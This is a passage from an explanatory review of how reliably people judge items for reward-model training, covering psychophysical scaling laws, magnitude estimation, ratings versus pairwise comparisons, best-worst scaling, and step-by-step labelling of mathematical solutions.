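Here $\varphi$ is the physical intensity, $\psi$ is the reported magnitude, and the exponent $a$ is the slope of the line. The exponent is about 0.3 for loudness against sound energy, so ten times the energy sounds about twice as loud. It is about 1 for the length of a line. Stevens put it at about 3.5 for electric shock, so a current 20% stronger feels almost twice as strong. Each doubling of the stimulus adds a fixed amount to the sensation under Fechner's law, but multiplies it by a fixed factor under Stevens's.

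Since people choose their own numbers, the experimenter has to put them on a common scale before averaging. Suppose one judge gives three sounds 10, 20 and 40, and another gives them 1, 2 and 4. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, which is 20 for the first judge and 2 for the second. Dividing each judge's numbers by that judge's geometric mean turns both sets into 0.5, 1 and 2, which shows that the judges agree completely on the ratios between the sounds.

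Arithmetic means would give more weight to the judge who uses bigger numbers. If the second judge had answered 4, 2 and 1, the exact reverse of the first, the arithmetic means would be 7, 11 and 20.5, which keeps the first judge's order. The geometric means would all be 6.3, and a tie is the fair result when two people disagree entirely.

On a logarithmic scale, dividing by the geometric mean is the same as subtracting a rater's offset, but it doesn't correct for differences in sensitivity. A third judge who answers 1, 4 and 16 ends up with 0.25, 1 and 4, and still disagrees with the other two about every ratio. Dividing the logarithms by their standard deviation would make this judge agree with the others, but it would also erase the ratios the method is meant to measure.

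### What the numbers distort

That third judge may hear bigger differences between the sounds or may just prefer big numbers, and we can't tell which from the answers. Averaging over a group gives a neat exponent, but exponents vary a good deal between people, so the average curve may not describe any of them.

People also avoid extremes. Psychologists have known since 1910 that judgments drift towards the middle of the available range. Stevens later found that people shorten the range of whatever they control. They use too narrow a range of numbers when assigning numbers to sounds, and too narrow a range of sounds when turning a dial to match given numbers. The first procedure therefore yields too low an exponent and the second too high a one, so an experimenter can run both and choose a value in between. The second procedure has no obvious counterpart for chatbot answers, since a rater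 can't adjust an essay's quality until it matches a given score.

Stevens and Eugene Galanter reported in 1957 that when people sort sounds or lights into a fixed set of categories, their ratings rise steeply at first and then flatten as their magnitude estimates increase. Stevens proposed that people use narrower categories at the faint end because they notice small differences more easily there. The two scales matched for qualities such as pitch, which vary in kind more than in amount. Warren Torgerson suggested in 1961 that people perceive only one relation between two stimuli and report it as a difference or a ratio depending on the instructions, which would mean that neither scale is the true one.

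The dispute matters in practice for reward models because training with squared error fits the spacing of the scores as well as their order. A model trained on magnitude estimates could rank the same answers identically to one trained on ratings, yet assign a reward difference several times as large between good and excellent answers.

Finally, people can reliably identify only a few levels of a stimulus. George Miller's 1956 review, *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, covered experiments in which listeners heard one tone at a time and had to identify it from a known set of pitches. They hardly ever confused two or three tones, but made frequent mistakes with five or more. As the set grew, the information in their answers levelled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to identifying six tones perfectly. The equivalent number of levels was about five for loudness and ten or more for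 the position of a pointer on a line. Spacing the tones further apart barely helped. Yet people can distinguish hundreds of pitches when they compare two tones played in succession.

A 100-point scale therefore doesn't enable one rater to distinguish a hundred levels reliably. The extra points do little harm if many raters score each item, because averaging can recover distinctions that no individual makes reliably. Using more dimensions helps more. Listeners could tell apart the equivalent of about 150 sounds when they varied in six ways at once, which is one argument for rating an answer on several criteria.

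### Tests on relevance and truthfulness

Loudness and line length are simple compared with anything a reward model has to learn. The relevance of a document to a search query, which no instrument can measure, is a closer match. In *On Crowdsourcing Relevance Magnitudes for Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2017), Maddalena, Mizzaro and colleagues had 1,481 crowd workers use magnitude estimation to judge 4,269 documents on 18 topics. Workers practised on three lines of different lengths, answered a question about the topic, and then gave each of eight documents any positive number. They chose their own first number because a fixed one tends to pull later answers towards it. At least ten people judged each document, producing more than 50,000 judgments for about $1,700.

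After normalisation by geometric means, the scores put 80% of document pairs in the same order as an earlier set of four-level judgments and 86% in the same order as the original yes-or-no judgments. The two earlier sets agreed with each other on 85%. The task design guaranteed part of the scores' agreement with the earlier judgments. Each batch of eight contained one document known to be highly relevant and one known to be irrelevant, and workers who put those two in the wrong order could not submit until they had revised their scores. In 2,376 of the 7,059 batches, only one pair could be checked against the four-level judgments, and it must have been that one.

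The size of the numbers was much less consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha among workers of 0.32. On 23 documents, the highest normalised score was at least 10,000 times the lowest. In most of these cases the workers seemed to be trying, but they could not give an irrelevant document a zero, so some gave it a tiny number instead. Not everyone thought in ratios, either. One worker scored two documents 54 and 76, as if the second were 1.407 times as relevant. Maddalena and colleagues checked whether each score was, to one significant figure, a simple multiple of some earlier one, and only about half the batches passed.

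The spacing of the scores affected how search engines ranked. Researchers use relevance labels to rank search engines, giving each level a value. Maddalena and colleagues changed the values of four levels from the usual 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The documents stayed in the same order of relevance, but the ranking of 100 simulated search engines changed. On a common measure of search quality, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order. Spacing can affect reward models in the same way, because training often has to weigh one large improvement against several small ones.

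They estimate that if the scores have a standard deviation of 2, seven workers per document are enough to place the average score within two points with 95% confidence. But their formula gives four workers for 95% confidence and seven for 99%. Two points is also a wide margin when typical scores lie between 2 and 15. Their smaller pilot, *Judging Relevance Using Magnitude Estimation* (2015), found that a scale with an upper limit also worked, so it isn't clear that people need unlimited numbers.

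In *The Magnitude of Truth*, Soprano, Tapu and colleagues (2025) tried the method on 120 political claims. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had sorted the claims into six levels, from "Pants on Fire" to "True", with 20 at each level. For each claim, ten US crowd workers searched for evidence and then rated its truthfulness with any positive number they chose. The comparison group came from an earlier study with the same claims and design, in which workers used PolitiFact's six levels.

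| Agreement with PolitiFact | Six levels, one worker | Magnitude, one worker | Six levels, ten workers | Magnitude, ten workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact level correct | 29% | 24% | 37% | 32% |
| Average error, in levels | 1.35 | 1.66 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pairs in the right order | 56% | 58% | 81% | 79% |

Individual magnitude estimates were noisier in absolute terms than ratings on the six-level scale but ordered claims no worse, and averaging ten workers removed most of the difference. Alpha between workers was 0.15 for magnitudes and 0.29 for the six-level scale, though the two were calculated with different formulas. When Soprano and colleagues drew smaller samples of workers, the six-level scale agreed better with the experts at one to three workers per claim, but there was no significant difference at four or more. This favours coarse scales for reward data, which often have only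 one or a few labels per item.

The scale was open-ended, but about 84% of the workers' numbers lay between 1 and 100, and a third were multiples of five. Many workers apparently treated the scale as a familiar score out of 10 or 100.

Soprano and colleagues conclude that magnitude estimation captures finer distinctions, mainly because the average ratings clustered among the false claims and again among the true ones, with a jump at "Half True". But they had first rescaled each worker's answers so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 5. Answers of 1, 5, 10 and 1,000 would become three values near 0 and one 5. This rescaling could have produced some of the clustering by itself, and they did not rescale the six-level answers they used for comparison. It also discarded the ratios, since 1, 2 and 4 become 0, 1.67 and 5. The standard way to average magnitudes is the geometric mean,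 which is zero if any answer is zero, so here it put only 21% of claims at the right level.

### From loudness to the quality of an answer

People who judge answers very probably have the same habits as raters in psychophysics experiments: they waver between close alternatives, favour round numbers and avoid the ends of the scale. When people judged relevance and truthfulness, as when they judged loudness, they agreed far better about order than about amounts.

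Thurstone's law also carries over, because it doesn't involve physical magnitude. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) gives the same formulas for loudness, distortion and quality. Weber's law and the power law don't carry over, because both relate a judgment to a physical quantity, and no physical quantity corresponds to the quality of an answer. An experimenter can measure how quickly a listener's numbers rise with sound energy, but if a rater gives every essay a 3 or a 4, no instrument can show whether the essays are similar or the rater is reluctant to use extreme scores.

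Thurstone wrote that only consistency among all the observed proportions can validate such a scale. If raters prefer C to B 76% of the time and B to A 76% of the time, they should prefer C to A about 92% of the time. If they prefer C to A only 60% of the time, one scale with equal noise can't describe their judgments, perhaps because they valued different things in different pairs. The risk that raters will do this is more serious for essays than for tones, because an experimenter can vary the loudness of a tone and nothing else.

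Even a perfectly consistent scale measures how reliably people can tell items apart, not how much the difference matters to them. Suppose raters compare two copies of an excellent answer, one with a misspelled word in the last line, and 98.3% prefer the clean copy. Case V puts the copies three standard deviations apart. Thurstone's full law allows a much smaller gap because it includes the correlation $r$ between judgments of the two copies. Raters who think highly of one copy will tend to think highly of the other, so $r$ is close to 1. If it is 0.95, the same vote implies a distance of only 0.67 standard deviations. The Bradley-Terry loss has no term for this correlation, so it pushes a reward model to penalize the typo heavily, even if the raters who noticed it hardly cared.

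## Are comparisons more reliable than ratings?

In most experiments that have collected both, people agree more often when they compare two items than when they rate them one at a time. The advantage is often smaller than the best-known figures suggest, and comparisons take more time.

The usual argument for comparisons is that raters don't need a shared scale. In the earlier model of a rater, the offset cancels when one person judges both items:

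$$y_{i2} - y_{i1} = b_i(q_2 - q_1) + (e_{i2} - e_{i1})$$

A generous rater and a harsh one can make the same choices even if they disagree on every score, because a consistent difference in generosity cancels out when one response's score is subtracted from the other's. Thurstone's model relies on the same subtraction.

If one person rates both items, subtracting one rating from the other cancels that person's general leniency or harshness, just as a comparison does. Comparisons do better than such ratings only if seeing two items together helps people judge more consistently or notice smaller differences.

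White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue against comparisons. A choice between two items carries at most one bit of information, whereas a five-level rating can carry up to 2.3. A choice also doesn't show whether either item is good, so a system that learns only from comparisons has no measure of how far it is from doing the task well. When the items are similar, people take longer and may choose wrongly. Comparisons can also require more work, since fifty items need 50 ratings from each person but form 1,225 pairs.

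### Students judging translations

Kreutzer and colleagues found little difference in reliability between ratings and comparisons. They used 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two English translations that were similar in length but far apart on an automatic measure of quality. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations from 1 to 5, and another 14 chose the better translation in each pair or said they had no preference. Each group saw a quarter of its items twice.

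| Krippendorff's alpha | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between people | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between people, after standardising each rater | 0.28 | – |
| Average person with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Between the most self-consistent people | 0.51 (8 people) | 0.39 (5 people) |
| Between people, without the most disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Comparisons have no rating scale to standardise. The students who compared translations repeated their own answers more reliably than those who rated them, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.16). They also found their task slightly easier, giving it an average of 5.7 on a scale where 10 meant very easy, compared with 4.8 from the students who rated.

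The choice of raters affected agreement much more than whether they gave ratings or comparisons. When Kreutzer and colleagues kept only the eight most self-consistent students, alpha, their measure of agreement between raters, nearly doubled for ratings. It rose less for comparisons, even with a stricter cut-off that left five people. Dropping up to 30% of the items put comparisons slightly ahead, but removing items that people disagree about raises agreement almost by definition.

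The reward model trained on ratings was also better than the one trained on comparisons. The researchers compared each model's scores for 1,314 new translations with the number of edits needed to turn each translation into a human one. Better translations need fewer edits, so a good reward model's scores should have a strong negative correlation with the number of edits. The correlation was −0.22 for the ratings model and −0.13 for the comparison model. Using only feedback from the most self-consistent students changed the ratings model's correlation to −0.23 and left the comparison model's at −0.13.

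Unreliable labels probably don't explain this gap. When the researchers replaced the human labels with ones computed from reference translations, the ratings model scored −0.26 and the comparison model still scored −0.13. The amount of data is a likelier reason, because there were 800 average ratings but only 400 compared pairs. To avoid overfitting to so few human labels, the researchers also drew about four-fifths of both models' training batches from 90,000 automatically scored translations.

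Finally, they trained a translation system using each reward model. The system's score on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the ratings model and to 27.8 with the comparison model.

### Experts judging paintings

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion after having the same people use both formats. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 works, divided into three categories of 50 with five specialists each. They first rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on five criteria, such as composition and brush technique. After two days' rest, they compared 612 pairs from their category on the same criteria and could declare a tie.

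The main measure was Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 when rankings show no agreement to 1 when they are identical. It averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and criterion.

Those two numbers come from rankings that use different amounts of data. An expert's ranking by ratings uses one score per painting, while the ranking by comparisons pools all 612 choices, with each painting appearing in about 24 of them. The ranking by comparisons would therefore be steadier even if a single comparison were no more reliable than a single rating.

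Zhao and colleagues also tested the two formats more fairly by turning each expert's ratings into implied choices on the same 612 pairs, counting equal scores as ties. Direct comparisons were still modestly more reliable, with an alpha of 0.373 against 0.309 for the implied choices. All five experts agreed on 42% of pairs with direct comparisons and 29% with implied choices.

Comparisons also took the experts much longer, about 108 hours in total against 7 for ratings, or roughly seven hours each against half an hour. One expert's comparisons produced a ranking that correlated 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. Three experts' ratings took about 1.4 hours in total and correlated 0.91 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. Three of the five experts will naturally resemble the full panel more than one does, so 0.91 overstates the benefit of adding raters. Even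 so, a project with a fixed budget should consider hiring more raters before it switches to comparisons.

Experts' personal habits showed up in both ratings and comparisons. Average ratings ranged from 2.30 for the harshest expert to 3.65 for the most generous, and the share of each expert's ratings that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. With comparisons, some experts never declared a tie, while others declared one on a quarter of pairs. Every expert chose painting A more than half the time, which suggests a bias towards A unless the better painting usually came first.

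### Using ratings to anchor comparisons

Comparisons give no absolute level, so Zhao and colleagues used a few ratings to set one. For each category and criterion, they picked up to six anchor paintings that the experts had rated about 2, 3 or 4 with little disagreement.

They then scored all the paintings with Elo, the rating system from chess. Every painting starts at 1,500 points, and each comparison changes its score $q_i$ according to how surprising the result is:

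$$q_i \leftarrow q_i + K(o_{ij} - E_{ij})$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and $E_{ij}$ is the result predicted from the current scores. $K$ sets the step size and starts at 32 for most pairs. If two paintings have equal scores, $E_{ij}$ is 0.5, so with $K$ at 32 the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. After each pass through the comparisons, the procedure moves every anchor 15% of the way back toward a target that depends on its rating. The targets for adjacent rating levels are 400 points apart. Finally, a logistic curve converts the points to a score between 1 and 5.

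As a check, they repeated the scoring with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. The two sets of scores ranked the paintings almost identically, with a correlation of 0.995, and differed by 0.16 points on average. Without anchors, the two methods still agreed on the order but differed by 0.28 points. This fits the idea that comparisons determine the order of the scores and ratings determine their level. It doesn't show that the fused scores are right, because both methods used the same comparisons and anchors.

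### Why the two studies differ

The translation study used two separate groups of students, and a few careless raters could have hidden or created a small difference between formats. Dropping half of the raters changed alpha by 0.22, while the formats differed by at most 0.04.

Its design also favoured ratings. Some of the German sentences were ungrammatical or hard to understand. Agreement that both translations of such a sentence were poor would have raised the alpha for ratings but not for comparisons, because each comparison was between two translations of the same sentence. A fairer test would turn the ratings into implied choices, as in the painting study.

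The painting study favoured comparisons in a different way, because the experts always rated the paintings first. By the time they compared them, they had already studied each one and scored it on every criterion. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this familiarity may have helped.

The coarse rating scale is a likely cause of the painting result. With 50 paintings and five levels, many paintings have to share a score, and an expert who gives mostly 1s and 5s produces even more ties. A direct comparison can separate two paintings that both deserve a 4. If ties are the main reason, a finer rating scale would close part of the gap. Differences in generosity can't explain the result, because adding a point to all of an expert's scores wouldn't change how that expert ranks the paintings.

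Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) found a larger advantage for comparisons in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*. Crowd workers compared answers to search queries on seven criteria. People or language models had written the answers using retrieved documents. After the researchers removed roughly the weakest quarter of workers, as estimated by a statistical model, alpha was 0.41 for comparisons. It was 0.21 for ratings on a four-point scale after the same correction. However, the ratings covered only 47 answers, while the comparisons covered 1,352 pairs, and removing weak workers does not correct for differences in how the remaining workers use the scale.

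In the same experiment, comparisons failed on about a fifth of the pairs, where the five workers reached no majority on most of the criteria. Three of the researchers then judged 30 of these pairs and agreed hardly better than chance (alpha = 0.03). They chose the neutral option more often than the workers did. An interface that forces a choice on pairs like these will mostly collect noise.

### When ratings and comparisons contradict each other

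If ratings and comparisons measure the same thing, the answer with the higher rating should also win the comparison. Bansal, Dang and Grover tested this in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) on 500 pairs of answers from a language model. Thirteen crowd workers rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared them in pairs. Four workers judged each item, and the analysis combined the labels of three.

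| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: A better | Comparison: B better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings equal** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| **A rated higher** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **B rated higher** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Ratings and comparisons gave the same result on 40.6% of pairs. Bansal and colleagues call the remaining 60% or so an inconsistency problem, but the two formats picked opposite winners on only 14.2% of all pairs. On another 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Ties are common with ratings because most answers scored above 4 and many got a perfect 7, which leaves no room to separate two good answers.

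Much of the disagreement may be ordinary noise. When the researchers checked a fourth worker's comparison against the majority of the other three, giving half credit when only one side declared a tie, agreement was 62.7%. Under the same rule, the ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63% of the time. Changing both the format and the workers therefore produced about as much disagreement as adding one more worker did. Combined labels should be steadier than a single worker's, so the format could still have some real effect. Both scores are low, since random labels with the same shares of ties and wins as in the table would score about 56%.

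Bansal and colleagues think that people attend to different qualities when comparing answers than when rating them. In one of their examples, workers who compared two answers chose the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated them marked the dense answer down for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which denser answers get higher ratings and accurate ones win comparisons, so the examples don't establish a general rule. Rating answers side by side also gave a different result from rating them separately on 58% of 500 pairs. Seeing a second answer may change how people judge the first, but repeating the separate ratings might have produced many of the same changes.

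The format used for evaluation also affected how much better one system looked than the other. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using labels from GPT-3.5, and had each pick the best of 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts. Human judges then evaluated these answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When the judges made comparisons, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points over the original system, and the ratings-trained model raised it by 5.3. When they gave ratings, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points respectively. With 553 prompts, that 0.7-point difference is too small to show that ratings favour a ratings-trained model. But a developer who tested only with comparisons would have seen a large advantage for the comparison-trained model that didn't appear in the ratings.

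### How many labels people give in half an hour

Ratings are faster to give than comparisons, and that speed can outweigh a small loss of reliability. White and colleagues had 20 people teach simulated robots to run, swim or do a backflip by judging video clips one or two seconds long. Each person spent 30 minutes marking single clips good or bad and another 30 choosing the better of two clips, in random order. They gave 14.0 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. For the running robot, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the clips looked so alike.

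With only two levels, the training objective is close to the one for comparisons. The reward model adds up the rewards it predicts for a clip and rescales the total to a number $\tilde R$ between 0 and 1. The chance of a "good" rating then simplifies to

$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\tilde R - b)}}$$

where $k$ is larger for less noisy raters and $b$ is the boundary between bad and good. If someone marks 40% of clips bad, the method places $b$ so that 40% of the predicted totals fall below it. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a fixed boundary in place of the second clip. In this model, a rating is a comparison with an imaginary clip that is only just good enough.

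In running and swimming, where the researchers could measure performance, robots trained on ratings did at least as well as those trained on comparisons. The evidence is thin, since only seven people trained each of these robots and one of the runs with ratings failed badly. The advantage of ratings is clearest among the three best participants. Participants found comparisons more demanding and frustrating than ratings, though they liked the two methods equally.

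White and colleagues didn't measure how consistent the ratings were. Each participant also trained a separate reward model, which avoided the main weakness of ratings, that people use the same scale differently. The result is therefore weaker evidence about chatbots, whose developers usually pool labels from many people.

One of the researchers trained the running robot three times with each number of rating levels from two to eight. It learned better with three to seven levels than with two or eight.

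### Best-worst scaling

Best-worst scaling gets more information from each comparison by asking people to pick the best and worst of several items, usually four. As *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) explains, if A is the best of four items and D is the worst, the answer settles five of the six possible pairs, all but B versus C. An item's score is the share of its appearances in which people chose it as best minus the share in which they chose it as worst. An item chosen as best half the time and as worst a tenth of the time scores 0.4.

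Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared the two formats on 3,207 English words and short phrases. Crowd workers judged how positive or negative each was, either by rating it on a nine-point scale or by best-worst scaling in groups of four. Both formats received the same number of labels, about 64,000. Split-half reliability, here the correlation between rankings from two random halves of the labels, was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling needed only 30% as many labels to reach 0.95.

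That saving depends on what counts as a label. Ratings reached 0.95 with ten labels per term. Best-worst scaling used an average of three, but each label covers four terms, so people had to consider each term 12 times. Kiritchenko and Mohammad say measuring mental effort was beyond the scope of their study. The method may well save work when people compare four words, which take almost no time to read, but it may not when each judgment requires reading four long chatbot answers.

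The gap was widest for positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. Part of this gap could arise because both halves of the labels used the same groups of four. A phrase that happened to be grouped with very positive ones would score too low in both halves, and the shared error would look like reliability. The effect is probably small across the full list, because terms that appeared in four groups gave much the same result as terms in eight, but it could matter more among phrases of nearly equal strength.

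Mohammad and Kiritchenko point out in *Best-Worst Scaling vs. Rating Scale Annotation* that ordinary agreement coefficients don't suit best-worst scaling. When two items are close, people will disagree about which is best, and their split votes correctly give the items similar scores. Likewise, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to a 55–45 vote gives the two answers nearly equal scores. Low agreement on comparisons is therefore less of a problem when several people judge each pair than when a reward model is trained on only one vote per pair.

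### Strong and slight preferences

A rater casting a single vote can still say how close the two answers are. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people's strong preferences are steadier than their slight ones. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had previously asked. One answer in each pair was written with access to personal details about the participant, and the other was written without it. Participants marked one answer as much better or slightly better, or marked the two as about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

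| First judgment | Same answer preferred after three days |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

The pattern matches expectations, but the sample is very small. Even if strength made no difference, a gap this large would appear about one time in six. The pairs also came from only ten people, so one or two inconsistent participants could have produced much of the gap.

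When shown pairs again, the painting experts repeated their choice on 78% to 93% of them, depending on the expert, but some pairs reappeared after as few as ten others, so the experts may have remembered their answers. When Kiritchenko and Mohammad had workers rate 180 terms twice on a nine-point scale, 37% of the ratings changed, by an average of 1.27 points, and changes were more common after longer gaps. Although only 32% of the chatbot preferences changed, ratings aren't necessarily less stable, because a nine-point scale offers many more ways to give a slightly different answer.

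After the retest, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its reward model only on strong preferences. This decision, based largely on 29 repeated pairs, cut the data from 673 preferences to 291. But a preference that changes often can still be informative. By the earlier formula for agreement between two equally accurate raters, a repeat rate of 59% corresponds to choosing one particular answer about 71% of the time, and a rate of 74% to choosing it about 85% of the time. Slight preferences would then be weaker evidence than strong ones, but still useful. Multiplying the loss by preference strength, as *HelpSteer2-Preference* did, keeps them in the training data and gives them less influence.

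## How reliably can people label each step of a solution?

A comparison or an overall rating takes one judgment, while labelling every step of solution A takes fourteen. On simple puzzles, people almost always agree on which step contains the first mistake. On hard problems, they agree fairly well about whether a solution contains a mistake, but much less about which step it is in.

### Why labelling usually stops at the first mistake

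After the sign error in step 9 of solution A, the remaining steps do correct arithmetic on the wrong numbers. One person could mark step 10 correct because it follows from step 9, while another could mark it incorrect because it brings the solution closer to 60 km/h. Both have read the step correctly but disagree about what its label means. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *ProcessBench* by asking only for the earliest mistake, as most protocols for mathematics do.

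Stopping at the first mistake also saves work. Lightman and colleagues point out that a labeller who can't easily check the final answer has to search for a mistake anyway, so reporting the first one takes little extra work. In an early phase of their project, labellers judged several possible next steps at each point and could write their own if all of them were bad. They spent so much time on long, uninteresting solutions that the researchers switched to having them label complete solutions and ended each task at the first bad step.

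The drawback is that later steps get no label, which matters more when an AI system can recover from a mistake. *PRO-Step*, which trains a system that searches for documents, keeps labelling after a failed search because the next query may succeed.

Some datasets have a rule for labelling the steps after a mistake, but the rules differ. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts label the actions of AI agents that use tools such as web search. After a mistake, every step that depends on it also counts as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated subtask. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, similarly counts a later step as wrong only if it relies on the earlier mistake. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, treat the logic of any step after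 a faulty inference as undefined. Steps 10 to 14 of solution A could therefore be wrong, undefined or unlabelled depending on the dataset, so researchers should check each dataset's rule before pooling such labels.

Carrying mistakes forward also makes agreement look higher. Suppose one person places the first mistake in solution A at step 9, another places it at step 10, and both mark every later step as wrong. They disagree about where the solution fails, but their labels match on 13 of the 14 steps, and kappa is 0.85.

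Fan and colleagues report 89.1% agreement and a kappa of 0.767 over 8,509 steps labelled under such a rule, so those figures don't measure how often two experts found the same first mistake. The experts also saw official solutions and labels from three AI models, which may have made them agree more often. However, the models' labels matched the final human labels only 67–72% of the time, so the experts didn't simply copy them.

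### Two early protocols

For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) collected step labels on solutions to grade-school problems. Annotators saw a reference solution and marked the first "major mistake", meaning a step that was wrong or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. The researchers then labelled every earlier step correct and everything from the mistake onwards incorrect.

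To qualify as annotators, candidates had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four test solutions, and only 21 of 91 passed. For 20% of the training problems, two people labelled each solution. Four annotators agreed with their partners on less than 75% of these duplicates, so the researchers dropped everything those four had labelled, which was 21% of the data. That left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

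After this cleaning, two annotators named the same first mistake 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. The two figures are close because each solution has several steps, so annotators seldom pick the same one by chance. The result slightly overstates agreement, since the researchers used the same duplicates to remove weak annotators and to measure agreement among the rest. It also describes a carefully chosen group working on easy problems with the solution in front of them.

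Lightman and colleagues collected about eighty times as many step labels for their dataset, PRM800K, and used harder problems. Labellers first had to match the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test problems. The researchers allowed for some ambiguity by marking every step that a labeller could reasonably call incorrect. They added another 10–20 test problems to each of the ten later rounds of data collection, removed labellers whose work had declined too much, and used common errors as teaching material.

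These labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one method. They also usually knew there was a mistake to find, because the researchers chose convincing solutions with wrong answers. Only 13% of the solutions in the ten main rounds ended correctly. Regular testing catches careless work, but a 75% pass mark is a minimum standard and doesn't show how often two labellers would choose the same step.

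### Agreement on easy and hard problems

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, show how reliable step labels can be under ideal conditions. People without special expertise looked for the first mistake in a language model's solutions to four kinds of puzzle: sorting words, tracking swapped objects, simple logic and arithmetic. At least three people checked each solution, and there were 300 solutions per puzzle type. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.979 to 0.998, where 1 is perfect agreement.

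These puzzles were chosen because mistakes in them are usually unambiguous. In one solution, the model sorts four words and leaves out "hypochlorite" when it combines two partial lists, an error anyone can see by comparing the lists.

The results differ for harder mathematics. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues had three experts with doctoral-level training label each solution. If the three disagreed, they added a fourth expert and then a fifth, and accepted a label once three experts had chosen it. The table shows how often the first three agreed.

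| Source of problems | Solutions with a mistake | Solutions without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competitions) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiads) | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Part of the gap between the two columns comes from the task, because experts who find a mistake can still disagree about where it is, while there is only one way to report that a solution is sound. The decline from school problems to olympiad problems is harder to attribute to the task, although solutions to harder problems are also longer, which may explain some of it.

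The table also leaves out the most disputed solutions. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, nearly always because no three of five experts agreed. The first three experts were unanimous on about 66% of the solutions that were kept, but on only about 46% of all solutions.

Disagreement seems to cluster on particular solutions. Of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions, 27% needed a fifth expert. If experts were equally likely to make a mistake on each of these solutions, the number that needed a fourth expert would imply that only about 9% needed a fifth. Some solutions are apparently hard for everyone or allow more than one defensible label, and hiring more careful experts would help less with those.

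Even these experts hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, which made their work slower and worse, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions.

In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to science and logic. Three annotators with bachelor's degrees looked for the first mistake in each solution and could skip problems beyond their knowledge. If they disagreed, they read each other's labels and reasons and could change their own labels, in up to two rounds. The researchers discarded about 15% of the solutions. All three annotators agreed on 72% to 92% of the rest, depending on the subject.

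Those percentages look better than the ones for olympiad problems, but they were measured after annotators had discussed the solutions. Some annotators will have spotted a real oversight, while others may have just given in. It is more telling that even after two rounds of discussion, one annotator still disagreed on 8–28% of the solutions that were kept.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that agreeing on where a mistake is is harder than agreeing on whether there is one. Six annotators checked the same 18 solutions to very difficult physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the reasoning contained a mistake, but they chose the same step as the location of the mistake only 43% of the time. The same people judged the same solutions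 each time, so differences in difficulty between solutions can't explain the drop. However, choosing among many steps leaves more room for disagreement than a yes-or-no judgment, and 18 solutions is a small sample.

In their main study, the researchers compared labels from physicists with labels from two AI models that had debated each solution. When both the physicists and the models found a mistake, they chose the same step 51% of the time, compared with about 15% for random choices.

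Agreement can also be modest when the questions don't involve difficult mathematics. Jacovi and colleagues had five annotators judge each step in answers to everyday questions, such as how much water a school uses in a week. Alpha was 0.46 for whether a step followed logically from earlier ones and 0.49 for whether a source supported its factual claims. In 18% of the answers, at least one step had no label that three annotators agreed on.

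Of the 52 disputed logic steps the researchers examined, 42% involved a problem with calculations or units, 31% involved an unclear reference, and 29% followed a faulty inference in an earlier step. Stopping at the first mistake is supposed to prevent this last kind of ambiguity.

### How small errors add up

A rater can be accurate on individual steps and still misjudge many solutions. Let $s$ be the chance that the rater correctly passes a sound step. If errors are independent, the chance of passing all $n$ steps of a sound solution is

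$$P(\text{pass}) = s^n$$

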